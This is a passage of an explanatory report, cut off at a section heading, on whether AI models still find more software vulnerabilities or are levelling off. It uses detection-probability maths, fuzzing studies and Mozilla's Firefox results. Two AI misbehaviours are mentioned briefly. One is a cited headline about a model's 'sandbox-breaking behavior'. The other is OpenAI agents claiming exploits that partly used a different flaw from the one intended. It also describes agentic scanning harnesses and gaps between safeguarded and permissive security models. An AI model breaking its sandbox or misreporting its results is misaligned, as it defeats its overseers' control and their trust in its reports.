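# Do New AI Models Keep Finding More Software Vulnerabilities, or Is Discovery Levelling Off?

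## What does it mean for AI vulnerability discovery to plateau?

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models to find software flaws that an attacker could use to cross a security boundary, for instance to read another user's files or run commands on someone else's machine. Specialists have looked for these flaws, called vulnerabilities, for decades, both by hand and with automatic tools. In 2026, language models began to find hundreds of them, even in programs that specialists had already audited heavily.

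Developers of the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) have received far more findings from newer models than from older ones. But the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has reported that new models found almost nothing in his code. Whether discovery is levelling off therefore depends on which developers you ask, and partly on what you mean by levelling off.

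### Vulnerabilities, identifiers and severity

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An exploit is a program or crafted input that uses a vulnerability, and writing one is a separate skill from finding the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account by the AI company Anthropic of its own model, reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but had a success rate close to zero at building exploits unaided.

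A CVE is a public identifier for a vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, but vendors don't always follow this. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company bundles flaws that its own staff find, and one identifier in the Firefox 150 release covers 154 bugs. Some other browser makers don't assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves. CVE counts are therefore a poor measure of how many flaws a model found.

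Severity ratings rank flaws by urgency, and each project sets its own scale. Mozilla rates a flaw high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and reserves "critical" for flaws of the same kind that are already public or that attackers already use. A moderate flaw requires the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. A low-rated flaw is an annoyance, such as a harmless crash. Mozilla's engineers normally rate a flaw by the type of crash, without first building an exploit, and assume that an attacker with enough time could exploit the flaw. Most high-rated flaws would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox, because an attacker would have to get through more than one of the browser's several layers of defence.

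### The search before AI

The oldest method is manual audit, in which a specialist reads the code and reasons about what an attacker could do with it. It can catch almost any kind of flaw, but it is slow, and few people can do it well. Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and flag patterns that often accompany errors. They cover a large codebase quickly but raise many false alarms.

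Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. Developers usually combine it with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not, because many of these errors would otherwise cause no visible crash. The combination suits programs in C and C++, in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it has found many flaws.

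Fuzzing also misses some bugs for a long time. FFmpeg, a library that handles video for a large part of the internet, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, yet Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in one of its decoders. The error appears only under a condition that ordinary video never meets and random variation is unlikely to produce. A reader who understands what the code is supposed to do can work out that condition, and language models have become better at this kind of reading.

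### Heelan's test of o3

A 2025 experiment illustrates what it means for a model to "find" a flaw. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, could find a flaw he had already discovered by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, a short description of the server and the type of flaw to look for. The model had no tools and could not run code. He repeated the request 100 times.

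The o3 model found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. It concluded that the code had no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from the same period, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan interpreted this as o3 being two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but with only one flaw and 100 runs per model, chance alone could explain the difference.

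Heelan then gave o3 more code, about 12,000 lines, and its success on the known flaw dropped to 1 run in 100. However, the other reports included a similar flaw that he had not known about, a real zero-day. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

A flaw's detection probability is the chance that a given model and harness will find it in one attempt. At 8% per run, ten independent runs have a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and a hundred runs are almost certain to. At 1% per run, a hundred runs still miss it more than a third of the time. A single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no flaws. On code that did contain a vulnerability, o3's most common answer was that there was none.

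### How an agentic scan works

The models of 2026 read code and also work as agents, which means they repeatedly issue a command, receive the result and choose the next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the code, the tools, the instructions and a way to test suspected vulnerabilities.

A scan begins by choosing where to look. In the set-up Carlini and colleagues describe, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting flaw. Files that only define constants get the lowest mark, and code that handles data from the internet or checks log-ins gets the highest. Agents then start at the top of the list, each on a different file, so that they do not all find the same bug. OpenAI's agents narrowed their search of the Linux kernel to about 7% of its code, the security-relevant part that users with few privileges can reach, according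 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

Each agent reads its code, proposes a flaw and writes a test case that should trigger it. The agent then runs the real program in an isolated environment and examines the result, often adding debugging code and trying several more times. If it cannot reproduce the flaw, it drops the idea. Mozilla's engineers consider this testing the decisive change. Their earlier trials, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 analysed code without running it, produced too many false alarms to be practical.

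AddressSanitizer makes confirming memory errors almost automatic, and Anthropic's team had found no false positives in FFmpeg when it published. A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash, so someone has to judge whether the program's behaviour is wrong. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so their results are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw.

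Operators remove duplicates from the surviving reports before counting them, because several agents may reach the same flaw by different routes and some reports repeat flaws that the maintainers already know about. Anthropic also has a second agent judge whether each report is real and interesting, which filters out valid but trivial bugs. It then pays outside specialists to validate reports before maintainers receive them. Human checks matter even when an agent has produced a working exploit. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux project, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one intended. OpenAI then added an independent check for this.

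A scan is one run of a model and harness over a codebase, or a stated part of it, at a stated budget. Its yield is the number of distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities that a test reproduces or that the maintainers accept. The definition includes the budget because finding a flaw can take many runs. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over the operating system OpenBSD and obtained several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

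### The models

Most of the evidence concerns a handful of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly all of them less than a year old:

- 16 April 2025: o3, whose launch OpenAI (2025) announced that day. It is now of historical interest only.
- Early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, with which Mozilla began its own agentic scans of Firefox.
- 7 April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers.
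- 7 May 2026: GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders, in a limited preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).
- 9 June 2026: Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* gives the date.
- 10 August 2026: GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work from its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol itself was in use some weeks earlier, as Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, makes clear.
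- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, for a limited set of organisations at first and for paying customers over the following days (The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* covered the launch).
- 5 November 2026: GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, reported it the same day.
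- By 10 November 2026: Claude Mythos 5.2, the subject of Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest of the group, a date that comes from Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Comparing models by name can mislead because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what their general versions will do in security work. Anthropic's Fable models share an underlying model with the Mythos models but have stricter safeguards, and when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Shivam reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced attack techniques, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards, completed 1.5%. Those requests go well beyond searching for bugs, but a disappointing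 scan with a general model may still reflect its safeguards as well as its ability.

### Three meanings of a plateau

People who say that discovery has levelled off may be talking about how many vulnerabilities successive scans of one project find. This is the number that maintainers see and that matters for their workload. It depends on the model, but also on the harness, the budget, the part of the code being scanned and the vulnerabilities already removed after earlier searches.

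A plateau may instead mean that newer models are no better than older ones at detecting a fixed set of flaws. To test this, researchers give each model the same snapshot, an unchanged version of the code. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark takes this approach with 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Because the flaws stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from better software. However, a model's training data may have included descriptions of the published flaws. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so progress on any such test must eventually flatten, whatever happens on other code. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted their older benchmarks and because a model cannot recall a flaw that nobody has described. But a search for zero-days has no answer key, so the researchers cannot tell what share the model missed.

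The third possible meaning concerns the latent stock, the vulnerabilities in a codebase that nobody has found. If the stock is running out, discovery must slow down however good the models become. Nobody can count it directly. Each discovery lowers it and new code raises it, sometimes by exposing an old mistake. The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. The latent stock is different from the backlog of reported flaws that haven't been fixed. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was describing the backlog when he wrote in November 2026 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports (ITPro, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*).

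The three quantities can move in different directions. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said of the year's work on Firefox that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs", and also that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery metrics of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. If he is right, the yield rose while the stock fell. However, Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and Grinstead's statement, as Help Net Security quotes it, contains no counts. A project's yield can also fall while models improve, through depletion, because earlier searches have already found the easiest flaws. At a capability ceiling, newer models no longer detect flaws that older models miss, and this can happen while the stock is still large.

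A little arithmetic connects the three. The expected yield of a scan is the sum of the detection probabilities of all the flaws in the latent stock:

expected yield = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

Here N is the number of flaws in the stock and each p is the chance that the scan finds that flaw. Suppose a scan finds five flaws. The project may have had ten, each with a 50% chance of being found, or five hundred, each with a 1% chance. If the maintainers fix the five and run the same scan again, they should expect two or three more findings in the first case and almost five in the second.

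## Why can the number of findings fall while models get better?

Suppose a project's maintainers scan their code with each new model and fix whatever the scan finds. If the number of findings starts to fall, the models may have stopped improving, or they may still be improving but have fewer vulnerabilities left to find.

### Yield over several scans

For one scan, the expected yield is the sum of the detection probabilities. For several scans with the same model and harness it becomes:

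expected yield of k scans = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ], summed over i = 1 to N

As before, N is the number of vulnerabilities in the code and pᵢ is the chance that one scan finds flaw i. The number of scans is k. One scan misses the flaw with probability 1 − pᵢ, so all k scans miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expression in brackets is therefore the chance that at least one scan finds it. Adding these chances over all N flaws gives the expected number of distinct findings.

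*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) applies the same formula to fuzzers, with a random test input in place of a scan. The idea behind the formula comes from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a tester looking for bugs to a biologist who catches insects in a rain forest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the collection.

The formula assumes that the scans are independent, so missing a flaw in one scan does not change the chance of finding it in the next. This is only roughly true of AI scans.

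### A falling count from improving models

In a hypothetical codebase with 300 vulnerabilities, 100 are easy to find, 100 are medium and 100 are hard. Three models each scan it once, one after another, and the maintainers fix every finding before the next model starts. Nobody adds new code.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an easy flaw | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of finding a medium flaw | 10% | 50% | 70% |
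| Chance of finding a hard flaw | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Easy flaws found, of those left | 60 of 100 | 36 of 40 | 3.8 of 4 |
| Medium flaws found, of those left | 10 of 100 | 45 of 90 | 31.5 of 45 |
| Hard flaws found, of those left | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 28.5 of 95 |
| **Expected yield, run in turn** | **70** | **86** | **about 64** |
| **Expected yield on the original code** | **70** | **145** | **195** |

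Model C is the best of the three at finding every kind of flaw, and on the original code it would have found almost three times as many as model A. But it finds the fewest when it runs last, because the easy flaws, which made up half of what it could have found, are nearly gone by then.

Hard-to-find flaws make up almost half of C's findings, compared with 6% of B's and none of A's. A maintainer who only counts findings will not notice this difference. Severity ratings won't reveal it either, because they measure how much damage a flaw could do, and a flaw that is hard to find may be harmless.

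Now suppose that models stopped improving after B, and that the third scan used a model no better than B. It would find about 31 flaws, so the maintainers would record 70, 86 and 31 instead of 70, 86 and 64. Both series fall at the end, and the maintainers cannot tell from the counts whether the third model was better than B, because they don't know how many flaws were left or how hard those were to find. They could find out by running B again alongside C, on the same code and with the same budget.

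The table also overstates the yields of later models because it assumes that all the easy flaws are equally easy. The flaws that A missed are probably a little harder than those it found, for B as well. In the extreme case, each model always finds the same flaws, including every flaw its predecessor could find. The yields are then 70, 75 and 50, the differences between the totals in the last row, and each one measures how much a model improved on the previous one. If every model improved by the same amount, the yield would stay flat, and the maintainers would call it a plateau.

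Chance matters more when the counts are small. If a scan could find any of many flaws, each unlikely to turn up, and it finds one on average, it will find none about 37% of the time. A drop from one or two findings to zero is therefore very weak evidence of a change in either the model or the code.

### A rising count without a better model

A rise in findings doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved either, because repeated scans with the same model also find more flaws. On the original code, one scan with model B finds 145 flaws, two find 184 and three find 202, which is more than a single scan with model C finds. Or suppose that A and B have each scanned the code once, and the maintainers then run B ten more times. They find 87 more flaws, where one scan with C would have found 64. Their record would show 70, 86 and then 87 flaws, although the last 87 came from a model they had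 already used.

A larger budget only helps with flaws the model has some chance of finding. Model A never finds a hard flaw, so its total cannot exceed 200 however many times it scans.

Coverage has the same effect. A flaw in a file that the harness never opens has a detection probability of zero with any model. If flaws are spread evenly through the code and the maintainers use B to scan a third of it this month and the rest next month, they will get about 48 findings this month and 97 next month.

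New code adds vulnerabilities of every kind, including ones that are easy to find. After the three scans in the table, about 80 vulnerabilities remain. If programmers then add code with 50 vulnerabilities of each kind, a second scan with C finds about 127, twice as many as the first scan with C.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) describes this process with an equation that accounts for flaws introduced by new code, flaws that are discovered, and flaws that disappear undiscovered, for example because someone deletes the code. The rate of discovery is proportional to the number of undiscovered flaws. A sudden improvement in searching therefore produces a burst of findings that depletes a large stock of these flaws. Afterwards the rate falls back to a floor that depends on how fast new flaws arrive.

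As an invented example, suppose programmers introduce 10 flaws a week and searchers find 2% of the stock of hidden flaws each week. The stock settles at 500, and searchers find 10 flaws a week. A better model that finds 4% a week will at first find 20, but the weekly count returns to 10 as the stock shrinks towards 250. By then the code has half as many hidden flaws, and the model is still twice as good as the old one. Faghani built the equation for a company's network of systems and tested it only in simulation, so it is useful here for its reasoning, not for any measured rate.

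### Faster searchers and better ones

The table treats a model as a set of probabilities. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, instead describe a searcher by how its rate of discovery declines over time. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and wanted to make debates about AI and security more precise. Their formula is a power law:

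R = C × t^(−α)

R is the number of vulnerabilities found per week, t is the number of weeks since the search began, and C sets the initial rate. The exponent α measures how quickly the search gets harder. A large α means some flaws are much easier to find than others, or the searcher is good at finding a few kinds of flaw and poor at finding the rest. A small α means the searcher keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones are gone. C and α both depend on the software and the searcher, so a high C may come from bad code or a good searcher.

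Integrating the rate gives the total number of finds, S, between times T₁ and T₂:

S = C / (1 − α) × [T₂^(1−α) − T₁^(1−α)]

If α is above 1, the total given by the formula approaches a limit and the search effectively ends, whereas if α is below 1, the total grows forever, though more and more slowly. As Lohn and Jackson acknowledge, no real program has infinitely many flaws, so the curve must eventually level off.

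They took their values from earlier studies. For outside researchers in bug bounties, which pay for reported flaws, α was about 0.4 and C about 6 a week. For a simple kind of fuzzer, α was between 2 and 4. For an 18-day fuzzing run on FFmpeg, they put C at about 85. With an α of 3, which fits that figure, the fuzzer finds many bugs at first but fewer than 43 in total after the first week, even if it runs for years. Mythos Preview later found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. A fuzzer's curve goes flat when that fuzzer has nothing more to find, which can happen long before the flaws run out.

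Lohn and Jackson then imagined two AI systems. One works ten times faster than the bounty hunters but has the same α. The other starts at the human rate, but its α is ten times smaller. The table gives the totals from their formula.

| Searcher | C | α | First week | First year | Ten years | Weekly rate after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters | 6 | 0.4 | 10 | 107 | 426 | 1.2 |
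| Ten times faster | 24 | 0.4 | 40 | 426 | about 1,700 | 4.9 |
| Better at hard flaws | 6 | 0.04 | 6 | 277 | about 2,500 | 5.1 |

The faster system does in its first week what the bounty hunters do in ten. Because they find fewer flaws in each successive week, ten times as many attempts yield less than ten times as many flaws. Under the bounty hunters' formula, ten times as many attempts multiply C by 10^0.6, or about four, so the faster system has a C of 24 rather than 60.

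The faster system finds more flaws each week for about the first 46 weeks. The better system then overtakes its weekly rate, and overtakes its total after a little over three years. A maintainer would see the faster system's rate start very high and fall by about four fifths within a year, while the better system's rate starts lower and hardly falls.

Speed raises k, the number of attempts, and a better searcher has a higher detection probability pᵢ for hard flaws. A new language model usually changes both, since it may be cheaper to run as well as more capable. It also joins a search that other models began. A project's record of findings will therefore probably consist of several short curves instead of one smooth one, each with a jump when a new model arrives and a decline as fewer of the flaws that model can find remain.

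Lohn and Jackson did not measure any AI systems. Their estimate of C for bounty hunters is rough, and it describes a crowd, where newcomers may notice what everyone before them missed. When one model scans the same code repeatedly, there are no newcomers, so the model's α may well be higher.

### Did OpenBSD's flaws thin out?

Depletion should be visible in software that people searched for years before AI. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) looked for it in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. The paper was responding to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whose data could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. If the rate was constant, finding and fixing flaws did little to make software safer.

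Ozment and Schechter collected every vulnerability reported in OpenBSD from May 1998 to November 2005, then searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each one was introduced. They separated flaws in new code from those already present at the start of that period, which they called foundational. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 62% were foundational. At least 61% of the code in the last version they studied was also foundational, so old code was contributing about its share of the vulnerabilities.

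Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A fitted reliability model estimated about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. But the decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the foundational flaws to be found, and the model estimated that about a third still remained when the study ended.

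These figures are good evidence that reports declined, but weaker evidence that the flaws were running out. The reports do not record how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill, and Ozment and Schechter say they could not correct for this. Reports may have declined because people lost interest in the old code. Ozment and Schechter also counted closely related flaws as one, which could make the decline look steeper. Effort mattered at Mozilla, where Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them.

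A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covers a much longer period. It examined 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both programs, but showed no clear trend in newly written code. The programs therefore seem to have improved because people repaired old code rather than because programmers learned to make fewer mistakes. Recent versions may look better than they are, though, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

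The AI model Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been in the code for almost all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, while reports of flaws were declining. Flaws in OpenBSD had become harder for people to find with the tools of 2005, but the decline in reports could not show how many a different kind of searcher would find.

### The cost of the next flaw

Fuzzing allows a cleaner test than vulnerability reports because the experimenter controls the effort. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They kept the fuzzer the same and simulated adding machines by dividing the recorded time of each discovery, assuming that twice as many machines would reach it in half the time. Real machines lose some time coordinating, so the same discoveries would take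 more machines than this method estimates.

Using more machines found the same flaws much sooner. On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added only roughly the same small number of new flaws, so the number of machines needed to find each additional flaw grew exponentially. A straight line fitted to the number of vulnerabilities found against the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation.

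This follows from the detection formula. If each attempt has probability p of finding a particular flaw, a fuzzer will probably miss that flaw until it has made about 1/p attempts, and will almost certainly have found it after several times that many. After 1,000 attempts, it has found most flaws with a chance well above 1 in 1,000 and few with a chance well below that. Doubling the attempts halves this threshold. If a program has about as many flaws with chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on, each doubling finds about the same number of new flaws. The rule would fail if all flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one were left.

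Böhme and Falk give an example of what this means for a defender. Suppose that Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines and they have stopped finding bugs. Google then uses 100 times as many machines and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on twice as many machines as that, for the same length of time, would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug.

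They also warn against judging a fuzzer by how much more code it covers in the same time, since even a small gain may have taken a lot of computing. They recommend comparing how long fuzzers take to find the same bugs. Similarly, a new AI model that adds only a few findings to a well-searched project may be much better than the last one.

### Do AI scans behave the same way?

When one model scans the same code repeatedly, the returns diminish. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The History Is the Detector*, using a scanner they had built at IBM Research to examine Pillow, a Python image library. Conventional software first selected 8,115 suspicious places in one fixed version of the code. GPT-5 mini then judged each place, and the researchers repeated this step ten times without changing anything.

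Each run reported a similar number of suspected flaws, between 125 and 147, but the flaws differed from run to run. Together the ten runs reported 243 different suspected flaws, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A second run added 32 new ones on average, and a third added 18. Model B in the invented example is similar, with 145 findings from its first scan, 39 more from the second and 18 from the third. Nobody ran tests to confirm the Pillow reports, so they show how much the model's judgement varies, not how many vulnerabilities Pillow has.

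In the same experiment, repeated runs could find only vulnerabilities in the places that the selection step gave the model to judge. That version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and the selection step missed 16 of them. Over ten runs, the model reported four of the other five at least once, though a typical run caught just one.

Repeated runs help more with some scanners than with others. The Mjolnir scanner checks the low-level code that a device relies on to start securely. Five runs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash left 25 distinct issues open, 16 of which appeared in only one run (*Mjolnir*, 2026). A single run of this scanner can therefore miss much of what even one model can find.

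Independence is more doubtful. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small models on 95 known vulnerabilities, with four passes each. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI scanners and had found all 95 flaws itself. On average, a single pass found 68% of what four passes found together. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which the chance of detection depends on the scanner's strength and the flaw's difficulty. Repeated passes agreed more often than independent draws would. Perhaps one pass affects another, or each model has blind spots that a single measure of strength does not capture. In either case, a second scan with the same model adds less than the formula predicts from average detection rates.

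The comparison with fuzzing fails when a new model arrives, because Böhme and Falk's rule assumes one fixed fuzzer and therefore fixed detection probabilities. Several security researchers pointed this out when they read the paper. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, observed that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, and that a fuzzer with better methods can reduce the effort of finding it "by orders of magnitude". A new language model may do this for many flaws at once. A flaw that one model finds once in 10,000 attempts may turn up in every third attempt with its successor, if the successor can follow a chain of reasoning that the older model almost always failed to complete. The effort then grows exponentially again, but from a much lower level. Records from real projects are needed to show how often this has happened.

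## What have browser makers reported as models improved?

Browser makers publish a list of security fixes with each release, so a sudden change is easy to see. Mozilla has been the most open, explaining who searched Firefox's code, with which models and how. Google has reported larger numbers for Chrome but published less about which model found what.

### Anthropic's search with Claude Opus 4.6

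Anthropic chose Firefox as a harder test for its models. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic then gave the next model, Opus 4.6, old versions of Firefox, and it reproduced a high percentage of their published flaws. Descriptions of those flaws may have been in its training data, so Anthropic asked it to look for new flaws in the current version.

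The search took two weeks in early 2026. It began in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and later moved to other areas. Opus 4.6 reported its first memory error after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked that flaw and sent it to Mozilla, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked for all the findings in bulk, including those Anthropic had not yet checked.

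Anthropic used an AI model to scan nearly 6,000 Firefox files and submitted 112 reports to Mozilla. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, 22 of these were security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, and each received its own CVE. The other 90 were lesser bugs. Some were failed internal checks of the kind that fuzzers also find, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had not. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but Mozilla's own engineers validated the flaws and fixed them in Firefox 148.

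### Mozilla's own harness

Mozilla then built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. Its engineers started with small experiments in which Opus 4.6 looked for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs web page content in processes with few permissions, called sandboxes. A sandbox escape lets an attacker who controls one of these processes reach the rest of the browser. Fuzzers are poor at finding the flaws that make this possible. To imitate such an attacker, the model is allowed to change Firefox's code inside the sandbox, but not the code outside it.

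At first the engineers watched each run and adjusted the instructions. Once the harness worked well, they ran many copies at once, each on a temporary machine with one file to search. They chose the files and functions using both human judgement and automatic signals. A second language model checks what the first one reports, according to Techzine's *Mozilla*. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead put the total at fewer than 15 false alarms. Most arose because the model had changed some condition, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing.

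In earlier years, outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox through one type of flaw, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block the whole type instead of repairing each case. In the harness's logs, the engineers saw that the models had tried this route many times without success. A scan can therefore find fewer flaws because a design change has blocked a whole type, even if nobody ever found the individual flaws.

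### April's 423 fixes

Anthropic next gave Mozilla an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

The software developer Simon Willison published the monthly figures behind Mozilla's chart of security fixes. Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in 2025, between 17 and 31 a month. It fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. April's total was slightly larger than that of the previous fifteen months combined.

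Mozilla has broken the April figure down by source. It gives exact numbers for Firefox 150 and for outside reports, and says the remaining 111 divide roughly into thirds.

| Source of the fixes in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in Mozilla's harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
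| Outside reporters | 41 |

The harness accounts for about four fifths of the total, and most of that came from one model. But the last two rows add up to about 78, more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Mozilla had noticed a clear rise in outside reports over the preceding months. Some of those reporters were probably also using AI, though Mozilla doesn't say how many.

### Comparing 22 with 271

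The two results are not a direct comparison of models, though journalists often treated them as one. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, writes that Mozilla had pointed Opus 4.6 at Firefox and that the model had flagged "just 22" flaws. Anthropic, not Mozilla, ran that search, using its own methods, within two weeks. Mozilla ran the later one with a new harness, many parallel machines and engineers who knew the code, and looked specifically for sandbox escapes. Any of these differences could have raised the count without a better model.

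Mythos Preview searched the code after Mozilla had already fixed many of the flaws that the older Opus 4.6 could find. It would presumably have found more in the original code.

Severity does not explain the gap either. Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, and about 13 times as many high-severity ones. Roughly two thirds of the flaws each model found were high-severity, so Mozilla did not reach 271 by counting trivial bugs that Anthropic had left out.

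A fairer comparison would use Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's harness. Mozilla's engineers say it found "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities there, but they give no number. The monthly totals allow a rough estimate. Mozilla fixed 137 security bugs in February and March, compared with 43 for two months at the 2025 average rate. Anthropic's search accounts for 22 of the extra fixes, which leaves about 70. These probably came from both Opus 4.6 in the new harness and outside reporters. Other models in the harness accounted for about 37 more fixes in April.

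Even if Opus 4.6 found all of these, its total would be around 110, compared with roughly 310 for Mythos Preview. That would still be a large improvement, but closer to threefold than twelvefold. This comparison would still be inconclusive, because Mozilla describes its early work with Opus 4.6 as small in scale, and a flaw found in March may have been fixed in May.

Mozilla's engineers credit both causes, writing that the models became much more capable and that they themselves became much better at directing them and filtering out noise. They also say that a better model improves every stage of the harness, from identifying a possible flaw to building a test and explaining the consequences. Their judgement carries some weight because they saw this after putting newer models into a system that already worked, but they give no counts. Mozilla is also not a neutral party. Anthropic and OpenAI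 both gave it free access to their advanced models, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a news report from Taiwan.

### Three identifiers for 316 bugs

Counting CVE identifiers would have given the opposite result, with 22 for Opus 4.6 and at most three for Mythos Preview. Mozilla issued a separate identifier for each of the 22 flaws from Anthropic's search because they came from outside the company. It grouped the flaws from its own harness under shared identifiers because it treated them as internal finds. Firefox 150 had three such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

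The three groups contain 316 bugs, 45 more than the 271 that Mozilla had announced. The other 45 came from Mozilla's usual work on Firefox, such as fuzzing and manual inspection, and from other models in the harness. Counting every bug in the groups therefore overstates how many Mythos Preview found, while counting only the identifiers misses almost all of them.

Mozilla has since begun issuing an entry for every internally found memory error instead of grouping them all, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated 13 October. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla made the change in anticipation of a possible new rule for CVEs.

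The number of identifiers will therefore be far higher in autumn than in spring, even if Mozilla fixed the same number of bugs in both. Under the new practice, each of the 316 grouped bugs in Firefox 150 would have had its own entry.

At about the same time, in September, Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every two weeks instead of every four. If it fixes bugs at a constant rate, each release now contains about half as many fixes. This makes the rate of fixes look lower, whereas the new identifiers make it look higher.

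### Firefox in the autumn

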